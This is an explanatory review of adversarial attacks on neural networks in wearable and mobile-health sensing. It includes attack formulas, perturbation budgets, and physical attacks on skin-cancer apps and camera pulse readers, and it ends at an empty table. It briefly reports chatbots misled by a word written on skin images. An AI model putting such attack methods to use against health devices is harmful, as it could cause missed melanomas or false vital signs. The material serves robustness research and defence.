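# Whether adversarial vulnerabilities found in computer vision and speech recognition carry over to ubiquitous computing and mobile health

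## What would it mean for these vulnerabilities to carry over?

Human activity recognition is the task of inferring what a person is doing from sensor data. In a typical system, a wrist-worn accelerometer, a chip that measures acceleration along three axes, takes fifty readings a second. Software cuts the stream into windows of about two and a half seconds, each holding 128 readings per axis, or 384 numbers in all. A neural network then gives each window a label such as "walking" or "sitting". If a window is correctly labelled "walking", someone who knows the network's inner workings can calculate whether raising or lowering each number makes "sitting" more likely, then shift every number slightly in the direction that does. The network now outputs "sitting", although the wearer was walking. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020) used attacks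 of this kind to try to make models that read wrist, chest and ankle accelerometers output "sitting".

The altered window is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, while its true label stays the same. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images, with speech a distant second. Ubiquitous computing (computers built into everyday objects, clothing and rooms) and mobile health (phones and wearables that monitor the body) use similar neural networks on quite different data. How far the image and speech findings hold there depends a good deal on the finding.

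In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they had chosen. They found a barely visible change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Adversarial changes to handwritten digits reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as large, which made the digits barely legible to people, still left about half of them correctly classified.

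In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then showed that an attacker can skip the elaborate search. They used a single calculation to alter a photograph of a panda, changing each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a well-known classifier mislabeled the result. Adversarial images can even work after being printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed such images on an office printer, photographed the printouts with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

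Attacks on speech recognisers took longer to develop, because a recogniser outputs a whole sentence and earlier attacks could only push it towards phrases that sounded similar. Carlini and Wagner (2018) overcame this limit in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They took 100 recordings, picked ten wrong transcriptions for each at random, and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser output exactly the chosen phrase every time. The noise they added was on average 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking in it. However, they fed the files directly into the software rather than playing them through a loudspeaker.

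Both weaknesses persist. For images, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows theoretically that small adversarial changes exist for most convolutional networks, a standard type of image network. For speech, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four recent programs that remove background noise from recordings and made them output gibberish. Fifteen audio researchers listened to output from three of the programs and could transcribe almost none of it. When asked to tell attacked recordings from clean ones, they were right 59% of the time, which is statistically hard to distinguish from guessing in such a small study.

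### How the attacks work

The methods that researchers have since tried on sensor data mostly come from image work. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its true label and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each input value increased slightly. The method uses only the signs of these rates and moves every input value by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. To force a particular wrong answer $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ instead of $y$ and subtracts the step to lower that loss.

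A toy case with made-up numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model reads only three accelerometer values, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and that they are $x = (0.30, -0.10, 0.55)$. The model computes a score

$$s = 0.8x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.4x_3 - 0.40$$

and outputs "walking" if the score is positive, "sitting" if it is negative. The score is 0.24 + 0.05 + 0.22 − 0.40 = 0.11, so the model outputs "walking". With the common logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient at this point is about (−0.38, +0.24, −0.19). The signs tell the attacker to lower the first value, raise the second and lower the third. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the new input is (0.20, 0.00, 0.45), the score drops to 0.16 + 0.00 + 0.18 − 0.40 = −0.06, and the output becomes "sitting". There are eight ways to move three values up or down by 0.1 each, and only this one changes the answer. That is why random noise makes such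 a poor attack.

The score moved by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this sum grows with the number of inputs while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. If a full window of 384 values had weights of the same average size and the same gap of 0.11 to close, an $\varepsilon$ below 0.001 would be enough. Real networks are not linear, and their average weight size and gap need not stay the same as inputs are added, so this figure only illustrates how tiny changes to many inputs can add up.

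Because a real network bends, the gradient at the starting point soon goes out of date. The basic iterative method (BIM), which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, therefore takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

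The clipping keeps each value within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. In one of their wearable experiments, Sah and Ghasemzadeh used 50 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is essentially the same procedure. It keeps the input within the set of changes the attacker may make, and usually starts from a random point in that set. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as a sign that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. The inference is reasonable, and it is why PGD became a standard test, but they checked it on only two small image datasets.

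The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem round. Gradient-sign attacks seek the most damage within a fixed allowance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before it converts scores into probabilities. As long as some other class outscores the target $t$, $f$ is positive, which pushes the optimiser to keep changing the input. The constant $c$ sets the weight of success relative to the size of the change, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still succeeds. A constraint keeps every input value within its valid range. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack can stop as soon as $t$'s score equals the highest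 score among the other classes, which leaves the example on the edge of the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ requires $t$ to win by a wider margin, which takes a larger change to the input. Carlini and Wagner recommended such high-confidence examples for fooling a second model.

### What the attacker may change and know

To define a "tiny" change, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and measure it with a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the biggest change to any single value, the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of values changed. In the toy case the change was (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), so its $L_\infty$ norm is 0.1, its $L_2$ norm is about 0.17, and its $L_0$ norm is 3.

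For images, the norms approximate what a human eye would notice, though Carlini and Wagner conceded that none of them does this perfectly. Anyone can still look at the altered panda and confirm that it is a panda. Few people could do the same with an accelerometer trace, so a perturbation budget for sensor data needs some other justification. These budgets are also not always small. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the lowest that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used between wearers, is a twentieth of the signal's full range.

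In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters, as the formulas above require. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, call the black-box setting the most realistic and give the example of someone who buys a commercial brain-computer interface and tries to attack it. Such an attacker can train a substitute model on the device's outputs, then craft a white-box attack on the substitute that may also fool the original. The white-box setting can also arise in practice, since anyone can download an open-source model and compute its gradients.

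Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one chosen wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Untargeted errors can be trivial. Kurakin and colleagues mention an image classifier that confuses one breed of sled dog with another, and a watch that mistakes walking for climbing stairs may not matter to its user. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim, and it depends on which inputs a study counts. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an untargeted attack that changes nothing has a 20% success rate, unless the researchers first exclude the inputs the classifier already gets wrong.

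### From the sensor to a decision

The sensors used in ubiquitous computing and mobile health have little in common except that they produce streams of numbers. Accelerometers measure acceleration, and gyroscopes measure rotation. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signal. Photoplethysmography (PPG) shines light into the skin and tracks the pulse from the light that returns. Wu and colleagues note that millions of watches and wristbands now include a single-lead ECG, and that researchers use PPG for many purposes besides measuring heart rate, including monitoring sleep and detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood sugar every few minutes from a probe under the skin. Other systems need no contact with the body. A Wi-Fi receiver's channel state information (CSI), which measures how the signal was altered on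 its way, changes when people move about a room, and a small radar can detect gestures or breathing from reflected radio waves.

Most ubiquitous computing and mobile health systems process data in similar steps. A sensor turns something physical into numbers, and software filters them and cuts them into time windows. Some systems then compute summary statistics for each window, while others pass the raw readings to a neural network. The model outputs a label or a number, and the system acts on it, for example by updating a step count, alerting a doctor or setting an insulin dose.

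The attack formulas apply at one point in this chain, the model's input, and assume that the attacker can set any value in the window to several decimal places. Someone who alters readings between the sensor and the model (a data-path attack) may come close to that. Sensor injection, which uses sound, light or radio waves to make the sensor report false values, gives much coarser control. The type of input also matters. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh compared types of classifier, they changed 45 summary statistics per window rather than the readings, and a set of altered statistics may not correspond to any movement a wrist could make.

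### Four questions in one

The question of whether these vulnerabilities "carry over" can mean at least four things, and a yes to one does not settle the others. Speech recognition is a useful precedent because it was once the new field to which vulnerabilities found in computer vision might carry over.

A white-box attack can show that the weakness exists in models that take sensor data as input. It does so if an accurate model fails under a change that leaves the true label intact, while random noise of the same size does it little harm. A failed attack doesn't prove that the weakness is absent, because a better attack may succeed. Image researchers learned this from defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built new attacks that beat it every time.

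Whether a model is vulnerable is a separate question from whether image attacks work on it. Speech models had the weakness, but the image attacks did not run on them unchanged. Carlini and Wagner had to compute gradients through the step that converts sound into frequencies and replace the loss with one suited to strings of characters. The informative experiment for sensors is therefore to compare a published attack, run unchanged, with a version adapted to the signal.

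Vulnerabilities could also carry over through transferability, meaning that a single adversarial example made to fool one model also fools another. Transfer is only partial even for images. In Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, examples made for one network produced error rates of 2% to 87% on the others, depending on the pair. Experts disagree about speech. In *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) cite a rival review which concluded that such attacks almost always fail between speech recognisers, but report that their own examples transferred from DeepSpeech to a commercial Microsoft system. Schwarzer and colleagues found that simple attempts to transfer examples between noise-removal programs failed. A convincing test for wearables needs a target model that the attacker has had no access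 to, preferably one trained on data from different people, body positions or devices.

The fourth question is whether defences carry over. The best known is adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples so that it resists them. The image network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still classified 46% of small colour photographs correctly under their strongest attack, which is much better than undefended networks but far from safe. They also found that a network must be bigger to resist attacks than to be accurate on ordinary images, whereas size made little difference among the four speech programs that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked. So lessons about robustness may not carry over even where the weakness does. To show that a defence helps a sensor model, researchers have to attack the defended model again, with an attacker who knows about the defence, and report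 how much accuracy the model loses on unaltered data.

### Why one example can fool two models

Transferability is surprising because we would expect two networks that start from different random parameters, perhaps with different designs and training data, to have different weaknesses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the two networks have learned the same real but fragile patterns in the data. Researchers on wearables have since borrowed this explanation.

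They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robust if it still does so after the attacker has done the worst that the permitted changes $\Delta(x)$ allow:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \quad\text{(useful)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0 \quad\text{(robust)}$$

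A useful, non-robust feature helps to predict the label on ordinary data, but a small change to the input can flip it. Standard training favours any feature that predicts the label, so a network will use non-robust features alongside the ones that people recognise. Two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same non-robust features.

In their most striking experiment, they took ordinary pictures, chose a new class at random for each, and added a change too small to notice that made a standard network output that class. They then relabelled each picture with its new class. To a person, the labels in the resulting collection look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on this collection did well on normal, correctly labelled test pictures. The tiny changes must have contained real information about the classes, since there was almost nothing else to learn from. In a companion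 experiment, they rebuilt the pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network with considerable resistance to attack, although its accuracy on natural images fell, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) notes in discussing the result.

Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a rival explanation, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, much like the toy model above. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea and found that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, the opposite of what that explanation requires. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the conclusion of Ilyas and colleagues but accepts that their view explains transferability well. Ilyas and colleagues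 also acknowledge that some adversarial examples have other causes, and cite a construction that exploits no such features.

Their experiments used image datasets, but the argument applies to any data in which some patterns predict the label but can be disrupted by small changes. A window of accelerometer data could well contain such patterns, perhaps a faint vibration of the strap that happens to accompany walking. Sah and Ghasemzadeh apply this account to wearables. They expect models trained on similar data to share these fragile features, and to share fewer as the data diverge. If they are right, the risk to a device depends heavily on what its sensor records and from whom.

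## How do wearable and health sensor data differ from images and speech?

Size is the easiest difference to quantify. The accelerometer window described earlier holds 384 values, while one second of speech sampled at 16 kHz holds 16,000 and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image classifiers, holds 150,528. An attacker benefits from combining many tiny changes, so a smaller input should be harder to attack. Some of the other differences help the attacker, some hinder the attacker, and a few mainly make it hard to decide what counts as an adversarial example.

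### Fewer values to change

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the damage from a fixed per-value budget to grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected that estimate. They start by treating the loss as a straight line near the input $x$, which now has $d$ values:

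$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big|\;\approx\;\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

This sum has the same form as the one in the toy case, and the damage depends on how it grows with $d$. Engineers start training with smaller weights when a neuron has more inputs, to keep the signal from growing from layer to layer. The typical weight shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the sum of $d$ terms grows like $\sqrt{d}$. It would grow in proportion to $d$ only if every term kept the same size.

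For the image and the accelerometer window, the predicted ratio is $\sqrt{150{,}528/384}=\sqrt{392}$, or about 20. An attacker should therefore need about 20 times the per-value budget to do the same damage to the window as to the image. The change that fooled the panda classifier was one 8-bit step, or 0.4% of the value range. Twenty times that is 8% of the range, which lies between the 5% and 25% that Sah and Ghasemzadeh allowed in the wearable experiments mentioned above. Those large budgets are therefore consistent with the theory.

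But the figure of 20 depends on several assumptions. The proof covers untrained networks with random weights, built from standard units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. It does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip some layers. The straight-line approximation is also less reliable for a change of 8% than for one of 0.4%.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged 32-by-32 pictures to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels, then trained networks with equal numbers of parameters on each size. After training, the summed gradient still grew like $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values, while accuracy on pictures without adversarial changes stayed the same. Strong adversarial training removed the dependence on size. Their smallest input had 3,072 values, eight times as many as the accelerometer window, and all their inputs were pictures. So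 for wearables, a factor of 20 is a rough expectation for undefended networks.

Some sensor inputs are large. One of the Wi-Fi datasets in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) has three channels, 114 radio frequencies and 250 time points, or 85,500 values per input. At that size, the predicted advantage over the image shrinks to a factor of 1.3. Any protection from small inputs therefore applies to short motion windows, not to sensor data in general.

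### Everyday noise

Wearables record in worse conditions than most cameras because straps slip and people sweat and move. A model that works in these conditions must tolerate some noise, but that tolerance may not protect it from attacks.

Tolerance of random noise protects a model only a little against adversarial changes. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that, for linear classifiers with $d$ input values, random noise has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as the smallest adversarial change that alters the output. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports a gap of at least 15 times in a worked example with 2,500 input values. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ is about 20 for an accelerometer input of 384 values and about 388 for an image of about 150,000 values. If two linear models can each just withstand random noise 20% as large as the signal, an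 adversarial change of about 1% would defeat the accelerometer model and one of about 0.05% would defeat the image model. The same noise tolerance therefore gives more protection on small inputs, although 1% is still a very small change.

These results assume noise that is independent from one value to the next. As Dang, Spathis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Human-centred artificial intelligence for mobile health sensing*, errors in real sensor data are correlated over time, so the factor for a real device could be quite different. Noise also makes slight tampering hard to detect, because an alarm sensitive enough to catch it would go off whenever the strap came loose.

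### Mixed units and missing hours

The three colour channels of an image share one scale, but health data often combine quantities that have no common scale. In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk, Kamran and colleagues describe a model trained on 27 variables from Apple watches and phones, including step count, heart rate, wrist temperature and body mass. The devices measure some of these throughout the day and others only overnight. The researchers combined the readings into hourly values, standardised every variable, and gave the model one week of data at a time.

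A single perturbation budget makes little sense for such a table. Half a standard deviation might be an unremarkable change in an hour's step count, but for body mass it could mean gaining ten kilograms in a few hours. Each variable needs its own limit, and the limits depend on one another, because a person who is running should also have a raised heart rate. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, lists correlation between sensors, continuity of the signal and the sensor's measuring limits among the constraints that distinguish time series from images. It concludes that these constraints can raise or lower vulnerability.

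Such constraints make an attack harder only if something enforces them. Physical laws limit an attacker who shakes a watch with sound waves, but one who edits the stored readings can make the heart rate contradict the step count, and a classifier not trained to check for contradictions will accept the result. Hourly averaging is a more dependable obstacle. If a watch measures heart rate once a minute, an attacker who wants to raise the hourly average by one beat per minute has to raise all 60 readings by one beat per minute or a single reading by 60.

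Wearable data have gaps because people take watches off to charge them and batteries die. Photographs have no real equivalent. Erturk and colleagues filled each missing hour with the overall average and added a second table marking which values were missing, which doubled the input from 27 to 54 columns. Each mark is either yes or no, so an attacker cannot change it slightly, but anyone who can block a sensor, or make its owner take it off, can flip the mark and replace the reading with the average. The usual norms describe this attack poorly because it changes few values but may change them a lot. Image research has mostly ignored this kind of attack. The researchers did randomly drop parts of the input during training, which may make their model less sensitive to gaps, but random gaps are a weaker test than gaps an attacker has chosen.

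### Different bodies, few volunteers

The same walk produces different sensor readings at the wrist, chest and ankle. Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that models trained on data from different body positions therefore learn different relations between readings and activities, and that an attacker has to take this into account. Readings also vary between people, who differ in gait, fitness and resting heart rate. These differences are stable enough that Erturk and colleagues used them to train their model to produce similar internal representations for two different weeks of data from the same person.

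This variety is no great obstacle to a white-box attacker, because the gradient already reflects the target model and the specific sensor window under attack. It should hinder a black-box attacker who has to build the attack on someone else's data. It also complicates detection, since a limit wide enough for every healthy user leaves a lot of room to tamper with any one user's data. A check against the wearer's own history could be much tighter.

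Mobile health datasets have also traditionally been small. Dang and colleagues list several examples, including a set of chewing sounds from five people. Small datasets matter mostly for defence. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved for a simple model of the data that learning to resist attacks can take far more examples than learning to be accurate, whatever the training method. They found a similar gap on image datasets. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) adds that the number of examples needed depends on how the data are distributed, so the number needed for accelerometer data can't be inferred from the number needed for photographs.

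Small datasets can complicate attacks. Dang and colleagues note that studies with few participants tend to use simpler methods, such as decision trees, to avoid fitting the model too closely to those few people. A decision tree has no useful gradient, so the attacks described earlier cannot run on it directly, and the attacker has to use a substitute model.

Some sensor data are plentiful. The Apple model used about 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people. But reliable labels are still scarce, because someone has to establish what each person was doing or which illness they had. The usual form of adversarial training needs those labels.

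### What "imperceptible" means when nobody is looking

Image researchers ask whether a person would notice an adversarial change. Applied literally to sensor data, this test means looking at a plotted curve, where changes are easier to see. Wang, Du and colleagues (2022), in *TSFool*, changed one value in a photograph by 38% and the result was hard to spot, but the same change to one point of an ECG produced an obvious spike. Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, compare altering a single reading to altering a whole line of an image.

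The fast gradient sign method does particularly badly on this test. It moves every reading up or down by the same amount, so the curve acquires a flat step wherever the gradient keeps its sign for a while. Gu and colleagues concentrated the change on the short stretch that best distinguishes the classes and removed its slow components, leaving a fast jitter that looks like noise. Their attack worked about as well as existing ones with a change about 17% smaller. Attacks on ECGs have instead smoothed the change, because a jagged heartbeat looks wrong. Both approaches are meant to keep a person from noticing the change, but a filter in the device could remove much of the fast jitter before it reached the model.

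A cardiologist may well look at an ECG, but hardly anyone looks at the accelerometer trace of a smartwatch. An attacker who adds a spike to that trace doesn't need to hide it from the human eye, only from any software that checks for it.

The requirement that the true label stays the same is harder to give up. If an attacker replaces a window of walking data with a genuine recording of sitting, every good classifier will output "sitting", and that output is correct even though the data are forged. At some point between a small change and complete replacement, an adversarial example becomes a forgery, and with sensor data only the perturbation budget marks that point.

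Some evidence suggests that ordinary norms are a poor measure of whether an altered sensor signal still belongs to its original class. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) reports that, in a dataset of activities and posture changes, the Carlini-Wagner attack altered several signals by 1.5 or more at their most changed point, yet many pairs of signals with different labels differed by less than that. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) reports a similar overlap for WISDM, a set of phone accelerometer recordings. Gradient attacks needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of the signals, while some signals from different classes were no more than 2 apart.

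The overlap shows that a norm of this size cannot guarantee that a window keeps its true label, but it does not show that the attacked signals actually changed class. A window can move a distance of 2 in hundreds of directions, and few of them lead towards a real recording of another activity. Some activities, such as walking and climbing stairs, may also look alike for a few seconds without any interference.

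Wang and colleagues come closer to testing that. Their "camouflage coefficient" compares the distance from the altered signal $x'$ to the average signal $m_i$ of its true class with the distance to the average $m_j$ of the class the model chose:

$$C(x')=\frac{\|x'-m_i\|/d_i}{\|x'-m_j\|/d_j}$$

Here $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the typical distances of each class's members from that class's average. A value above 1 means that the altered signal is relatively closer to the wrong class. Across ten datasets, examples from the fast gradient sign method, the simplest image attack, averaged 1.08, those from the Carlini-Wagner attack 0.94, and those from the paper's own attack 0.81. On this measure, many successful fast gradient sign examples look closer to forgeries. However, the measure requires signals that line up in time. If windows of walking data start at random points in the stride, their average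 is nearly flat and does not resemble a real walking signal.

### Substitutes for the human eye

Researchers have proposed several other ways to keep an altered signal close to the original. A smoothness constraint limits how abruptly the change can vary from one reading to the next, which suits body movement because limbs have mass. But a constant offset also satisfies this constraint, and in accelerometer data it can look like a tilt of the device, which may be the only difference between sitting and lying down. A physiological plausibility constraint rules out changes such as a heart rate that triples between two beats, but it doesn't ensure that the correct label stays the same. For example, a normal heart trace could be changed into an equally plausible trace of atrial fibrillation.

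Belkhouja and Doppa limit the change in summary statistics instead. For each statistic $S_i$, they require

$$\|S_i(x')-S_i(x)\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i$$

so that no sensor channel's value may move by more than $\varepsilon_i$. They used the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either skewness (how lopsided the values are) or kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). None of these depends on the order of the readings. Someone could shuffle a window of walking into nonsense and leave all of them exactly as they were. Autocorrelation, which does depend on order, was on their initial list of candidates but not in the final set.

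Elastic distances take order seriously but forgive small shifts in time. The best known is dynamic time warping, which Belkhouja and colleagues use. It pairs up the readings of two signals $x$ and $z$ of length $T$, may match one reading with several, and finds the cheapest pairing by filling in a table. With absolute differences as the cost, the entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of that table is

$$D(a,b)=|x_a-z_b|+\min\{D(a-1,b-1),\;D(a-1,b),\;D(a,b-1)\},\qquad \mathrm{DTW}(x,z)=D(T,T)$$

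The signals (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) contain the same bump one time step apart. Their Euclidean distance is about 1.4. Dynamic time warping matches bump with bump and zeros with zeros, so it gives a distance of 0, which seems right if the shift comes from someone taking a step a fraction of a second late.

Belkhouja and colleagues argue that dynamic time warping keeps adversarial examples within their true class better than Euclidean distance does, and they show that it separates the classes more cleanly on one dataset. But they also prove that, for the same numerical bound, dynamic time warping allows every change that Euclidean distance allows and more, so it helps only if attacks succeed within a tighter bound. It suits tasks such as recognising walking, because a slightly uneven walk is still a walk. It is less suited to detecting atrial fibrillation, which is diagnosed from uneven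 timing between heartbeats, because a distance that discounts timing differences could rate a recording of atrial fibrillation as similar to a healthy one.

### Putting budgets on one scale

Most sensor studies still use ordinary norms, in units that are hard to compare. Image researchers often allow each value to change by 8/255 of its range. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* instead sets the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which limits the Euclidean length of the change relative to that of the signal:

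$$\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\le 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

A higher number of decibels therefore means a smaller attack.

| Budget | What it limits | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 on an image | each value | 3% of the value range |
| 0.5 on data scaled from −1 to 1 (Sah and Ghasemzadeh) | each value | 25% of the value range |
| 40 dB | the whole change | 1% of the signal's norm |
| 20 dB | the whole change | 10% of the signal's norm |
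| 10 dB | the whole change | 32% of the signal's norm |
| 5 dB | the whole change | 56% of the signal's norm |

The percentages in the first two rows are not comparable with those below them. Suppose an accelerometer window has 384 values between −1 and 1, with a root mean square of 0.3. Its norm is $0.3\times\sqrt{384}$, or about 5.9. An attacker who moves every value by 0.5, a quarter of the range, makes a change with a norm of 9.8. That is 167% of the signal's norm, far beyond even the 5 dB budget.

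A 20 dB budget can also allow a change that the per-value budget of 0.5 would not. On the same window, it permits a change with a norm of 0.59. This is only 0.03 per reading if spread evenly, but the full 0.59 could also fall on a single reading.

Energy budgets also depend on where a scale's zero is. Skin temperature might stay near 34 °C and vary by only a few degrees, so a 20 dB budget on the raw readings would let an attacker shift them all by 3.4 °C, which may be the whole normal range. Wang and colleagues noticed that time series often have large values but a narrow range, so they divide the size of the change by the range of the data.

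## What happens when the health sensor is a camera or a microphone?

Some health sensing systems take images or audio as input, like the systems targeted in the original attacks. Phone apps classify moles from photographs, cameras can measure a pulse from a face, and other software analyzes coughs, breathing or speech. Findings from image and speech research are most likely to carry over to these systems, although researchers have tested some of them far more thoroughly than others.

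### Photographs of skin

A skin-cancer app is an ordinary image classifier with a medical purpose. In *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, Oda and Takemoto (2025) attacked three such apps without access to their models. They trained eleven substitute networks on public skin images and used each one to design a pattern of 25 faint coloured dots. Then they printed the patterns on transparent film, stuck them over a tablet's lens, and pointed the tablet at pictures of melanomas and harmless moles on a monitor. Each pattern is a universal perturbation, one fixed change that makes a model misclassify many different inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user will photograph.

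With the pattern designed on ResNet-18, a standard image network, DermoApp missed 76% of the 67 melanomas it had recognised without the sticker. SkiniveMD missed seven of eight, and Blemish Types missed nine of 17. These figures exclude melanomas that the apps had already misread without the sticker, which for SkiniveMD were 60% of the total.

The sticker rarely caused a harmless mole to be classified as cancer. In DermoApp, this happened with one mole out of 46. When Oda and Takemoto tested the dots digitally on their own networks, most of the misclassified images were labelled as vascular lesions. DermoApp only separates melanoma from everything else, so dots that made a lesion look vascular would cause it to miss a melanoma but still label a mole correctly.

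Some of the stickers' effect on the apps may come from having any coloured film on the lens. The paper reports no test of a random-dot sticker on the apps, which would have helped to check this. Random dots did almost nothing in the digital tests, but the pattern designed on one small network, MobileNetV3, also transferred poorly there, fooling the other networks on at most half of the images. That pattern still made DermoApp miss 64% of the melanomas the app had previously recognised, compared with 81% for the best pattern.

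*AI in Dermato-Oncology* reports that a single misleading word, written on a skin image or in its metadata, cut the accuracy of three general-purpose chatbots to almost zero. That attack relies on the chatbots reading the word, so it doesn't show whether small changes to pixels would also fool them.

### A pulse read from the face

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the face. Haemoglobin absorbs light, so the skin's colour changes with every beat, too little for anyone to see but enough for a camera to record. Remote photoplethysmography recovers the pulse from these changes.

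Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021), in *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, attacked RPNet, a neural network that takes 135 frames of video (one and a half seconds) at 64 by 64 pixels and outputs one point of the pulse wave per frame. Software joins the waves from overlapping clips and reports the strongest frequency in each 30-second window as the heart rate.

RPNet has no classes, so the attackers chose a false pulse wave $t$, a sine wave at the heart rate they wanted, and changed the video to bring the network's output closer to it:

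$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,t)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_k,t)\|_1},\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})$$

This is the basic iterative method with a running average $g$ of past gradients, which helps the attack avoid getting stuck. They set $\mu$ to 0.9 and took 50 steps of size 1/50, so no colour value could change by more than 1 on the usual 0 to 255 scale.

The researchers tried false rates from 20 to 240 beats per minute on videos of 11 people. The estimated heart rate was closer to the false rate than to the true one 99.9% of the time. The average error rose from 2.1 to 67.8 beats per minute, although the second figure mostly reflects how far the chosen rates were from the volunteers' real ones.

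Speth and colleagues then restricted the attack to what a lamp could do. It worked just as well when it applied the same colour change to the whole frame, and when it could only add light. The first restriction reduces the number of values the attacker controls in each clip from more than 1.6 million to 405, about as many as an accelerometer window contains. In the most restricted version, the attacker knew nothing about the person's current pulse and cycled the added colour up and down at the false rate. The estimate was still closer to the false rate than to the true one 93% of the time.

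For the physical attack, the researchers placed a flickering coloured LED just below the chin, out of the camera's view. They recorded five two-minute videos of each of four volunteers, one without the attack and four with it set to 40, 120, 200 and 300 beats per minute. They also ran the videos through POS and CHROM, two older methods that combine the colour channels by a fixed formula and need no training.

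| Method | Average error without LED (beats per minute) | Average error with LED (beats per minute) | Time spent closer to the false rate |
|---|---|---|---|
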